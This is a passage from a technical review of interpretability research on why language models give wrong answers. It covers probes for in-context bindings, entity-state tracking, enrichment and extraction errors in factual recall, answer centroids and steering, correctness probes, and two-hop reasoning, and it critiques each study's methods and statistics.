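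The method also turns some correct answers into errors when the probe is wrong. Out of 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B would answer 320 correctly without steering. Steering would correct about 210 of the 680 errors but introduce about 115 new ones, for a net gain of about 95 correct answers.

Steering worked here, unlike in the attempts on medical questions and missed hazards, perhaps because the target is specific to each prompt. But the success is limited to certain models and kinds of binding. In a separate implementation with a fixed layer, steering corrected at most 18.9% of the errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Probes also did little better than the baseline on errors where a later instruction had replaced the original pair or where the pair applied only within a stated part of the prompt.

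Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried writing the probe's answer into the prompt before the query. This raised accuracy by an average of 0.205 across six models, but lowered it by 0.053 in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which already answered 94% of the prompts correctly.

### What the output scores already contain

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up by two of the researchers from the same month, argues that the probe's accuracy on errors does not show that the model had the correct binding in its hidden state and lost it on the way to the output. An error means only that the model's top choice was wrong, and the full set of output scores may still contain the right answer.

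In the counterexample, the label Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The hidden state equals Z, and the model computes the scores (0, Z − 2) for the two possible answers.

| Z | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Model's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | No |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z = 1. A probe on the hidden state would give the right answer in all of these cases. But so would a rule that reads the second score, which is −2 when Z = 0 and −1 when Z = 1. The scores have therefore lost no information about Z, and the model errs only because it picks the higher one.

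In general, let R be the final hidden state, S the scores and Ẑ the model's choice. The uncertainty H that remains about Z can only stay the same or grow at each step:

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

In the counterexample, these values are 0, 0 and 1 bit. Comparing a probe with the model's answer mixes the two steps. Finding out whether the output map discards the binding requires comparing the hidden state with the scores.

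Ravulapalli and Chadha made this comparison with Pythia-1.4B. They trained one linear decoder on the final hidden state and another on the 25 scores, then tested both on prompts with a new wording. On the 193 prompts that the fully trained model answered wrongly, they found no detectable advantage for the hidden state. The log loss (the average of −log p for the correct answer) was 0.007 lower for the decoder trained on the scores, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher.

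This is weak evidence that the hidden state and the scores are equally informative. The hidden-state decoder was right on 14.0% of the errors and the score decoder on 18.1%, while guessing among the six tasks in the prompt would give 16.7%. Neither decoder reliably recovered the binding with the new wording, perhaps because each had only 20 training examples per task. The comparison also used the final hidden state, whereas the probes in *Legible Failures* used earlier layers. A binding that is easy to decode halfway through the network could be harder to decode by the final layer.

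Another of their experiments supports the counterexample more clearly. Six models had to track the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe often recovered the right one, but it never did better than the model's own logits. In 29% to 41% of cases, the recovered value was the model's second choice.

The follow-up also shows that decoding and repair can develop separately. After 8,000 training steps, steering Pythia-1.4B towards the true answer already corrected 239 of 298 errors, but steering towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. At the end of training, the two methods corrected 241 and 174 of 271 errors, respectively. Wrong answers from the probe may have limited the early repair, but the saved results aren't enough to distinguish this from changes in how the model responds to steering.

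### Entities whose state changes

The bindings discussed so far stay the same throughout the prompt, but in most texts people and objects move or change. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that linear probes could recover the current state of entities from BART and T5, two older models, as a text progressed. This suggested that models update a description of the situation as they process a text.

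*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) finds a different process in newer decoders. The models read a description of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and then had to list what was in one box. In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the last token could tell whether an object was in that box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). The box's earlier contents also didn't become decodable at earlier layers than its final contents. The model seems to gather the relevant statements once it reaches the question, instead of updating the boxes after each instruction.

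This doesn't necessarily conflict with the propositional probes, which combine information from many tokens, whereas Tang and colleagues looked for a complete description in the last token. But they also couldn't decode the states of the boxes after each instruction from that instruction's own tokens.

An instruction such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" leaves a removal tag on the word "jar", which makes the jar a less likely answer for every box, not only Box 2. Probes could also detect the removal at the box number, and did so more accurately there than at "jar". But the tag at the box number did not control the output, because the model still left the jar out when the researchers erased it. Erasing the tag at "jar" in early layers brought the jar back into the answer.

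This flaw doesn't show up in ordinary test prompts, because each object occurs in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which a tag on the object would cause errors, and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object, and how many of these errors disappeared when they erased the tag at the best layer.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: errors | CodeLlama-13B: fixed | Llama 3.1 70B: errors | Llama 3.1 70B: fixed |
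|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, when another box does | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Removing a pill from one box when another box also contains a pill | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Removing a peach and then putting it into another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The explanation for these errors is unusually well supported. The researchers identified the mechanism, used it to predict where the model would fail, and then reversed many of the failures by erasing the tag. The peach is a partial exception. CodeLlama-13B often left it out even without the tag, probably because the task also requires working out that the peach was put back after it was removed. The larger model made this error in only about three of the 300 prompts, so its 50% figure means little.

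## Wrong answers to single-fact questions

The prompts in the binding experiments stated every fact the model needed. When a prompt contains only a question, the model has to supply the fact from its weights. A wrong answer may then mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it for this question. More training data might fix the first problem, while rewording the question may be enough to fix the second.

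Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how common the two cases are from models' answers, without using hidden states. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and sampled eight answers to each question about them. They counted a fact as encoded if most of a model's answers were right on at least one of two prompts that included the text preceding the fact on Wikipedia. They counted it as known only if most answers were right on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at that club).

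Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, since a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. But reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded and could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that failed retrieval is a common cause of errors, at least for facts prominent enough to appear on Wikipedia.

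### How a model recalls a fact

To find where retrieval fails, we need to know how it normally works. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced retrieval in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which is completed with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the attribute.

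Feed-forward blocks in the lower layers add many related attributes to the hidden state of the subject's last token. For the subject "Iron Man", the logit lens showed words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 top-ranked tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%.

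The relation then reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention in the upper layers extracts the requested attribute from the subject's state. Geva and colleagues established this order by preventing the last token from attending to other words over a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest effect at later layers. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attribute ranked first under the logit lens in the update from at least one attention block. In the subject's own state, the attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention doesn't simply copy the top-ranked word.

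This account leaves out about a third of the prompts and describes only correct answers. The layers involved also differ between models. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) finds that the feed-forward blocks most active in producing facts are in layers 12 to 18 of Llama 3.1 8B and layers 20 to 26 of Mistral 7B. These blocks were less active for hallucinated facts, though still more active than for function words.

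### Enrichment and extraction errors

If recall has two main stages, an error could begin in either one. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) classifies errors by the stage where they begin. In an enrichment error, the lower layers don't add the right attribute to the subject's state. In an extraction error, they add it, but attention in the upper layers doesn't select it. The study used models that are long out of date, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest.

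The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of every feed-forward block at the subject's last token and recorded the right answer's best rank across all layers:

r = min over l of rank(right answer in LogitLens(FeedForward(l, subject)))

They classify the error as an extraction error if r is within the top 1% of the vocabulary (the top 320 tokens in Llama 2), and as an enrichment error otherwise.

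| | Llama 2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment errors (share of errors) | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors (share of errors) | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it lacks general knowledge. But Pythia was slightly less accurate than GPT-J and had less than half GPT-J's share of enrichment errors. The difference may instead reflect how well the logit lens works on each model. The 1% threshold is also lenient. If the rankings at different layers were unrelated, a random token would pass it in at least one of Llama 2's 32 layers about 28% of the time. The right answer can also pass without ranking above other plausible answers, such as other cities when the question asks for a city.

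A causal experiment supports the division on average. The researchers added random noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the cases where the noise shifted the model towards the right answer, and swapped the outputs of single blocks between the noisy and original runs. The lower feed-forward blocks had the largest effect for enrichment errors, and the upper attention blocks had the largest effect for extraction errors.

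The two types of error also differ in the model's outputs. Noise failed to make the model favor the right answer in 86% of attempts for enrichment errors, but in only 45% for extraction errors. The paper states that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but the entropy in its table is lower for these errors (4.54, compared with 4.76), which would mean the models are more certain.

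Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to strengthen both stages. On reworded versions of questions that Llama 2 had answered wrongly, accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. They applied both corrections to every error, so the result doesn't test whether the classification of individual errors was right.

### The same fact in two wordings

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, looked for facts that Llama 2 7B got right with one wording of the prompt and wrong with another. For example, it completed a statement about Isaac Barrow's field of expertise with "mathematics", but when the prompt asked for his professional field and ended with "It is", the model replied that this was not clear from the biographical information.

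For each pair of prompts, the researchers used the logit lens and the tuned lens to plot a token's probability at every layer. The probability of the right answer typically rose steeply around layer 20 of 32 when the model answered correctly, but usually did not when it answered wrongly. At its best layer before the output, the right answer ranked first in an average of 31% of failed runs, compared with 78% of successful ones. In some failures, the right answer became more probable in the middle layers but then lost to another token, partly because the last feed-forward blocks suppressed it.

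The wrong output had a different curve and, under the tuned lens, was often already present in the first layers. A linear classifier that used the output token's curves from both lenses could distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an accuracy of 87.9% for Llama 2 7B and 82% to 88% for three other models. It doesn't need the right answer as an input. However, the curves extend to the last layers, so they include much of the model's final confidence, and the published comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only that confidence. The random split also allows different wordings of the same fact to appear in both the training and the test data.

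The early rise of wrong outputs may partly reflect the type of word they begin with rather than a failed recall. In a sample of about 200 errors, only about half named a wrong entity, and the rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies. These replies often begin with a common word such as "not", which early layers tend to favor anyway.

Some answers scored as factual errors contain no false statement. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but failed afterwards on an exact-match test. In 77.3% of these cases, the problem was the format or length of the answer.

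### Answer centroids

The most detailed recent study, *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026), measures where hidden states lie relative to each other, without translating them into words. Rana asked four open models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports). Many questions share an answer. For example, "Argentina" can be the country of a person, a town or a film.

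For each layer, Rana recorded the hidden state h of the prompt's last token and averaged the states of all questions to which the model gave the same answer a. This average is the answer centroid:

c(a) = (1/n) · Σ h(q), summed over the n questions q that the model answered with a

A question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards the centroid of Chile. The centroids come from questions about half the subjects, and the tests use questions about the other half.

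Readability is the share of test questions whose state lies closer to the centroid of the model's answer than to that of any other answer of the same kind. Before measuring distances, Rana rescaled the states so that a few dimensions with very large values wouldn't dominate. In every model, readability jumped within a single layer. The onset layer is the first layer at which readability is at least halfway from chance to its peak. Unlike prediction depth, which describes a single prediction, the onset layer describes a whole set of questions.

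| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 58% | 67% | 48% |
| Onset layer | 15 of 32 | 20 of 28 | 26 of 42 | 10 of 16 |
| Onset as a share of depth | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at onset | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Peak readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

With shuffled answers, readability was 6% to 8%, and the spelling of the question alone gave 11% to 18%. Some information about the answer is therefore present before the onset. The jump was much smaller for sports answers (7 to 19 percentage points) than for the other kinds (41 to 52).

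The centroids appear to represent the answer, not the type of question. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, centroids from one type of question, such as people's citizenship, identified the answers to other types 91% of the time. Removing the directions that the model uses to output the answers' names left readability at 94%. A centroid might still represent a plan to say a particular word, since such a plan could use other directions in the middle layers.

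### Moving a state to the right answer

To test whether the model uses the centroids, Rana took questions that the model had answered wrongly and changed the state at one layer to

h′ = h + c(right answer) − c(given answer)

Before the onset, these moves corrected at most 1% of the errors. At 90% of the network's depth, they corrected 97% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 94% in Qwen2.5 7B, and 83% in Llama 3.2 1B. Random moves of the same length produced the right answer in 2% to 4% of cases.

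Early moves are smaller because the centroids are closer together in early layers, but their size doesn't explain why they fail. In Llama 3.2 1B, a move 17% as long as the state corrected 36% of the errors at the onset layer. Before the onset, even moves 44% as long as the state corrected no more than 4%, the same as random moves. Early moves may fail because the answer reaches the last token only at the onset and overwrites any earlier change. Rana has not tested this, but it would fit Geva and colleagues' account of extraction.

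A repair can succeed even if the model never had the right answer. Suppose a model wrongly answers "Chile" when asked for the citizenship of the Argentine Aníbal Ponce. The experimenter looks up the right answer, computes the centroid of Argentina from other questions, and moves the state there. The model may now say "Argentina" even if it stored nothing about Ponce, because the move supplied the answer. Moving states to the centroid of a third, randomly chosen answer produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. The experiment shows that the later layers respond to a state's position relative to the centroids, but it gives little evidence about whether the original state contained the right answer. The binding repairs described earlier give better evidence of this, because a probe chose their target without access to the right answer.

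In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested the connection between reading an answer and repairing it. They asked 500 factual questions of each of eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a failure as readable if the first token of the right answer scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. With a trained probe, 27% to 31% of the failures were readable, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. With the logit lens, 23% to 42% were readable. The researchers used three reading methods in all, which often gave different results for the same failure, and only 10% to 16% of failures were readable with all three.

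To repair a failure, they adjusted the final hidden state h along the direction u that the output map uses for the right token:

h′ = h + (T − h·u) · u

The target T is the median value of h·u among the model's correct answers. Moving h·u to T put the right token first in 83% to 92% of all failures, whereas a random change of equal size did so in at most 0.6%. Readable failures were harder to repair than unreadable ones, which is evidence against the idea that a readable answer is one the model almost gave. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures in which the right token trailed by a similar margin, those readable with the logit lens recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often, though the difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight models. The repair often fixed only the first token, and the complete answer was correct in 31% to 38% of the repaired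 runs.

Using a state from the model's own successful run avoids one of these problems. For 18 to 45 questions per model, the researchers found one prompt format that led to the right answer and another that didn't. They copied the state about three quarters of the way through the network from the successful run into the failed one, which made the right token the top prediction in 56% to 89% of cases. States from successful answers to other questions did this in at most 12% of cases. The inserted state again carries the answer, but here the model had retrieved it without help, so it can't have failed simply because it lacked the knowledge.

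Giving a model part of the answer raises the same difficulty. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, a separate paper with a similar title, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started models' replies with the first token of the right answer. Across 16 models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. But some of these corrections could be guesses, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it.

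To control for this, Sok and colleagues gave four models both the correct first token and the first token of another question's answer of the same type, matched so that the model assigned the two about the same probability. They used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates. The models continued the correct token with more confidence in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that models have some information about answers they fail to give, but the effect is much smaller than the repair rates might suggest.

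### Near misses

Rana calls an error a near miss if the model picks the right answer at least three times out of four when it sees the same question with four options, in a different order each time. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of the errors in the three larger models, but only 6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Independent random guesses would pass this test about 5% of the time, so some of the small model's near misses may be luck.

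The difference was already visible at the onset layer. In near misses, the centroid of the right answer was typically the closest or second closest to the hidden state. In other errors, its median rank was between 4 and 8. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing near misses from other errors.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer's centroid at onset | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
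| Rank of the right answer in the final output | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence in the given answer | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The hidden state shows the near miss earlier than the output does, but adds no clear information about it. Both rankings require knowing the right answer, so they can help explain a known error but can't detect an unknown one. Only confidence can be measured without the right answer, and it detected errors at close to chance in two models.

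### Signals in the answer itself

The studies above mostly examine the state just before the answer. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) looks for signs of error throughout the generated text. It trains linear probes to predict whether an answer is correct, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. The probes predicted correctness well at the end of the question, less well as the model wrote, and best at the tokens that state the answer, such as those of "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". In practice, a language model has to find these tokens before a probe can be applied to them.

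The table shows the AUROC on trivia questions (TriviaQA), a test of gender bias in resolving pronouns (Winobias), and mathematics problems. The method in the first row uses only the lowest logit among the answer's tokens.

| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct: trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics | Llama 3 8B Instruct: trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
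| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The choice of token made a large difference, especially in mathematics. On trivia questions, which are the closest to single-fact recall, the best probe for Llama 3 was only 0.04 better than the logits.

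These probes transferred poorly to other tasks. Most of the transfer scores were above 0.5, but Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, to allow for signals that reverse between tasks, so no score could fall below 0.5. When they subtracted the logit method's score, little of the probes' advantage remained. The probes did transfer somewhat between tasks that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one, which fits the earlier failure of a trivia-trained direction on GSM8K.

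They also tried to predict the kind of error. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and sorted the questions by the pattern:

- The model refuses to answer at least half the time.
- It answers correctly at least half the time.
- It gives the same wrong answer at least half the time.
- A right and a wrong answer each occur at least five times, at similar rates.
- It gives more than ten different answers.

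A probe on the model's single most likely answer predicted some of these patterns well, with an AUROC across the four models of 0.84 to 0.90 for many different answers and 0.85 to 0.88 for refusals. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for a repeated wrong answer and 0.61 to 0.68 for two competing answers. The probes therefore detect the lack of a settled answer much better than they detect a stable false belief. The categories don't identify the causes of the behavior. A model may repeat the same wrong answer because it stored a false fact or because it reliably fails to retrieve the true one.

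Finally, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose one of the 30 sampled answers. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of question, including those where the model usually gave a wrong answer but occasionally the right one. This is stronger evidence than a repair with the known answer, because the probe chose without access to the right answer. But they compared it only with the model's most likely answer, a random choice and a majority vote, not with choosing the answer with the best output logits. Several papers from 2026 challenge the claim in the paper's title, and it is still disputed whether the hidden states contained more information than the output.

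## Questions that chain several facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Lennon is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the two facts. HotpotQA also contains two-hop questions, but it supplies the facts in a passage. Here the model must recall both facts from its weights, in the single pass through its layers that produces the first token of the answer.

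A model that writes out its reasoning avoids this limit. Once it has written "John Lennon", it can look up his spouse starting from the first layer again. The experiments below are therefore weak evidence of how well current reasoning models answer such questions. They are useful because the intermediate step has a name, so researchers can check whether and where the hidden states contain it.

If the model gives a wrong answer, there are at least five possible explanations:

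- It doesn't know who performed the song.
- It knows this, but doesn't form a representation of Lennon when it processes the longer question.
- It forms the representation too late for the remaining layers to use it.
- It forms the representation in time, but fails to retrieve Lennon's spouse.
- It retrieves the spouse, but "John Lennon" gets a higher score and becomes the answer.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the two facts, either. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can learn a direct link between two names that often occur together, such as Imagine and Yoko Ono. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three without such shortcuts.

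Early evidence suggested that models were less reliable at using the second fact than at recalling the first. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested, for example, whether mentioning "the singer of 'Superstition'" made a model internally recall Stevie Wonder, and whether stronger recall helped it use what it knew about Wonder's mother. On average, they found substantial evidence for the first effect but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models were better at recalling the bridge entity (here, Wonder), but not at using it.

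### Locating the two steps

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers where each step takes place. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions from the Wikidata database, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six Llama and Pythia models. To exclude shortcuts, they removed questions that a model could answer without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They kept a wrong answer only if the model answered both single-fact questions correctly, which makes missing knowledge an unlikely cause. This left 202 to 595 wrong answers per model.

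They then used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the last token of "Imagine" and for the final answer at the last token of the prompt. They took the hidden state from each layer, inserted it into every layer in turn while the model processed a second prompt that asks for a description, and generated three continuations each time. They counted an entity as present if any continuation named it. The table shows how often they found each entity and the average layer at which it first appeared.

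| Model (layers) | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers | Final answer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 47%, layer 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 33%, layer 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 40%, layer 17.2 |
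| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 57%, layer 29.2 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 50%, layer 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 78%, layer 4.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 65%, layer 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 61%, layer 6.3 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 52%, layer 17.2 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared in an earlier layer, on average, than the final answer. Biran and colleagues conclude that the lower layers find the bridge entity, the middle layers pass it to the last token, and the upper layers use it to find the answer. If the bridge entity appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain the second fact.

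The evidence that the bridge entity appears later when the model answers wrongly is weaker. The delay is clear in Llama 3 8B, smaller in Llama 3 70B and Pythia 12B, and negligible in Llama 2 7B. In the other two models, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. Right and wrong answers differ much more in whether the final answer appears at the last token, but that measure is close to the outcome it is meant to explain. Even so, the right answer appeared in a third to two thirds of the runs that ended in a wrong one.

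Biran and colleagues also found that information usually moved from the source entity to the last token earlier when the model answered wrongly. In Llama 3 8B, they first detected this movement at layer 7.5 on average for wrong answers and layer 10.2 for right ones. When it answers wrongly, the model might pass on information about the song before it has identified the performer. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because one of their tests used a looser criterion for wrong answers. The test blocks attention between the two positions over seven layers. Any change in the generated text counted as an effect for wrong answers, while for right answers the model had to stop giving the right answer. The looser criterion would tend to detect an effect earlier.

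### Feeding a late state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching to test whether the upper layers lack the second fact. They ran the model on a question, saved the hidden state at one position after a late layer, and ran the same question again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, a representation of Lennon that formed at layer 20 could pass through layers 10 to 20 again, where the model may be able to look up his spouse.

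Back-patching at the last token of the source entity repaired 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. At the last token of the prompt, it repaired 36% to 62%. Most repairs at the end of the prompt came from moving a state from the upper layers into the lower ones, as the theory predicts.

These percentages are hard to interpret because an error counted as repaired if any pair of a source layer and an earlier target layer produced the known right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each of 496 pairs had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed for about 39% of the questions. Real pairs aren't independent, but a control is still necessary. The finding that 100% of the right answers stayed right doesn't provide one, because it also required only one pair to leave the answer intact. Biran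 and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since a user wouldn't know which pair to choose.

Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, avoided the search by fixing their intervention in advance. They studied two versions of Ouro, a model that sends the text through the same stack of layers four times and can give an answer after each pass. Each prompt lists which person has which box and which color is in each box, followed by a question such as what color is in Bob's box. After one pass, the two models failed on 42% and 35% of these questions, though both answered nearly all the single-fact questions correctly.

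The researchers saved the last token's queries, the vectors attention heads use to search earlier positions, from the third pass and inserted them into the first pass at the same layers and heads. This corrected 90% and 97% of the errors that the third pass would have fixed. Inserting queries from another question corrected only 24% and 21%, where chance was 25%.

Mu and Wang then used queries from a prompt in which Bob had a different box. In 45% to 48% of cases, the model answered with the color of that box in the original prompt. It gave the other prompt's answer in only 8% to 13% of cases. The queries thus seem to carry the bridge entity more than the final answer. In the larger model, however, about a third of the answers instead matched the list position of the other prompt's answer.

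This repair is much better controlled than back-patching, but it doesn't carry over easily to the Lennon question, because Ouro had both facts in the prompt and didn't need to recall either. On natural questions with supporting passages, the larger model's repair rate was 34%, compared with 19% when the queries came from another question. The two rates were essentially the same in the smaller model. Similar transfers in two ordinary transformers added at most 9 percentage points, though they spanned at most 16 layers.

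### When the bridge entity becomes the answer

The bridge entity can also cause an error by being too prominent. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) studied questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the right answer is Leopold. They compared Leopold's score in Llama 2 7B with the scores of two likely mistakes, Maria (Mozart's mother) and Constanze (Mozart's wife).

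In 568 cases where all the entities were people, the right answer ranked first in 52.3%, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the answer that skips the first relation in 5.3%. The bridge entity accounted for nearly nine in ten of the errors. Its share is probably lower in ordinary use, because the comparison included only these three candidates, not unrelated wrong answers.

The word order helps explain these mistakes. A decoder can't use later tokens, so the hidden states at "mother" are the same whether the prompt continues with "is" or with "'s spouse is". In the first case the model has to answer "Maria", so the upper layers at "mother" prepare that name. When the last token attends to those layers, the model is strongly biased towards "Maria", even if the prompt asks for her spouse.

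To measure these influences, Yu and colleagues calculated how much each small component v of a layer's output raises the log probability of the model's prediction s when added to the hidden state h:

importance(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

When the model answered incorrectly, the components that read from the position of "mother" had much more influence than when it answered correctly. This information reached the last token at around layer 28. The parameters that combine an entity with a relation to produce an answer are mostly in layers 20 to 31, so only the last few layers could still use it to find the spouse. Those layers raised the probability of "Leopold", but the same information raised the probability of "Maria" more.

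This account partly agrees with *Hopping Too Late* that information about the bridge entity arrives late. But in this account the second lookup does begin, and a competing result outweighs its output. Yu and colleagues base this mainly on measurements of influence during normal runs, and report a similar trend from activation patching. The diagnosis may also depend on the wording of the prompt. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", both relations come before the song, so the hidden states at "Imagine" can already contain information about the spouse relation.

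Yu and colleagues then added a component that lets a lower layer attend to the upper layers' states from an initial run, including those at other positions. The model adds the result to the lower layer's input and repeats the run. After they trained this component at layer 6, accuracy on two-hop questions rose from 6.5–11.5% to 37.0–47.8% in four models. For the Mozart question, the last token at layer 6 drew mainly on layers 27 to 30 at the word "mother", as the researchers had intended.

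The improvement is evidence that the lower layers can use information from higher layers, but the published comparison doesn't cleanly test the diagnosis. It uses the original models as the baseline rather than models that received the same training without back attention, so some of the gain may come from learning the format or the type of question.

### Final answers that appear before the bridge entity

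Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve one fact after another. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a dataset with questions that chain two, three or four facts. They sorted the questions into three groups:

- Correct: the model answers the full question and every single-fact question correctly.
- Incorrect: it answers every single-fact question correctly but fails on the full question.
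- Missing: it fails on the full question and on at least one single-fact question.

The table gives the number of questions in each group for Llama 3 8B.

| Group | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 609 | 330 | 275 |
| Incorrect | 420 | 477 | 397 |
| Missing | 301 | 451 | 168 |

In Llama 3 8B, 58% of the errors came from questions for which the model could state every fact separately, compared with 34% in the weaker GPT-J. Dividing errors this way gives some information about their source without using any hidden states.

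Liu and colleagues then examined the correct group. If a model works through the facts in order, the first bridge entity should appear at the subject (the entity named in the question) before the final answer appears at the last token. The next table shows the average layer at which each first appeared. Descriptions generated from early layers may name a common country or city by accident, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 10% of descriptions most similar to the question, selected either across the whole dataset or separately for each question.

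| Model and selection | Two facts: first bridge | Two facts: final answer | Four facts: first bridge | Four facts: final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all descriptions | 4.61 | 10.11 | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| Llama 3 8B, best 10% overall | 6.34 | 12.20 | 5.93 | 5.76 |
| Llama 3 8B, best 10% per question | 5.43 | 11.53 | 5.88 | 5.10 |
| GPT-J, all descriptions | 4.35 | 8.38 | 5.37 | 9.47 |

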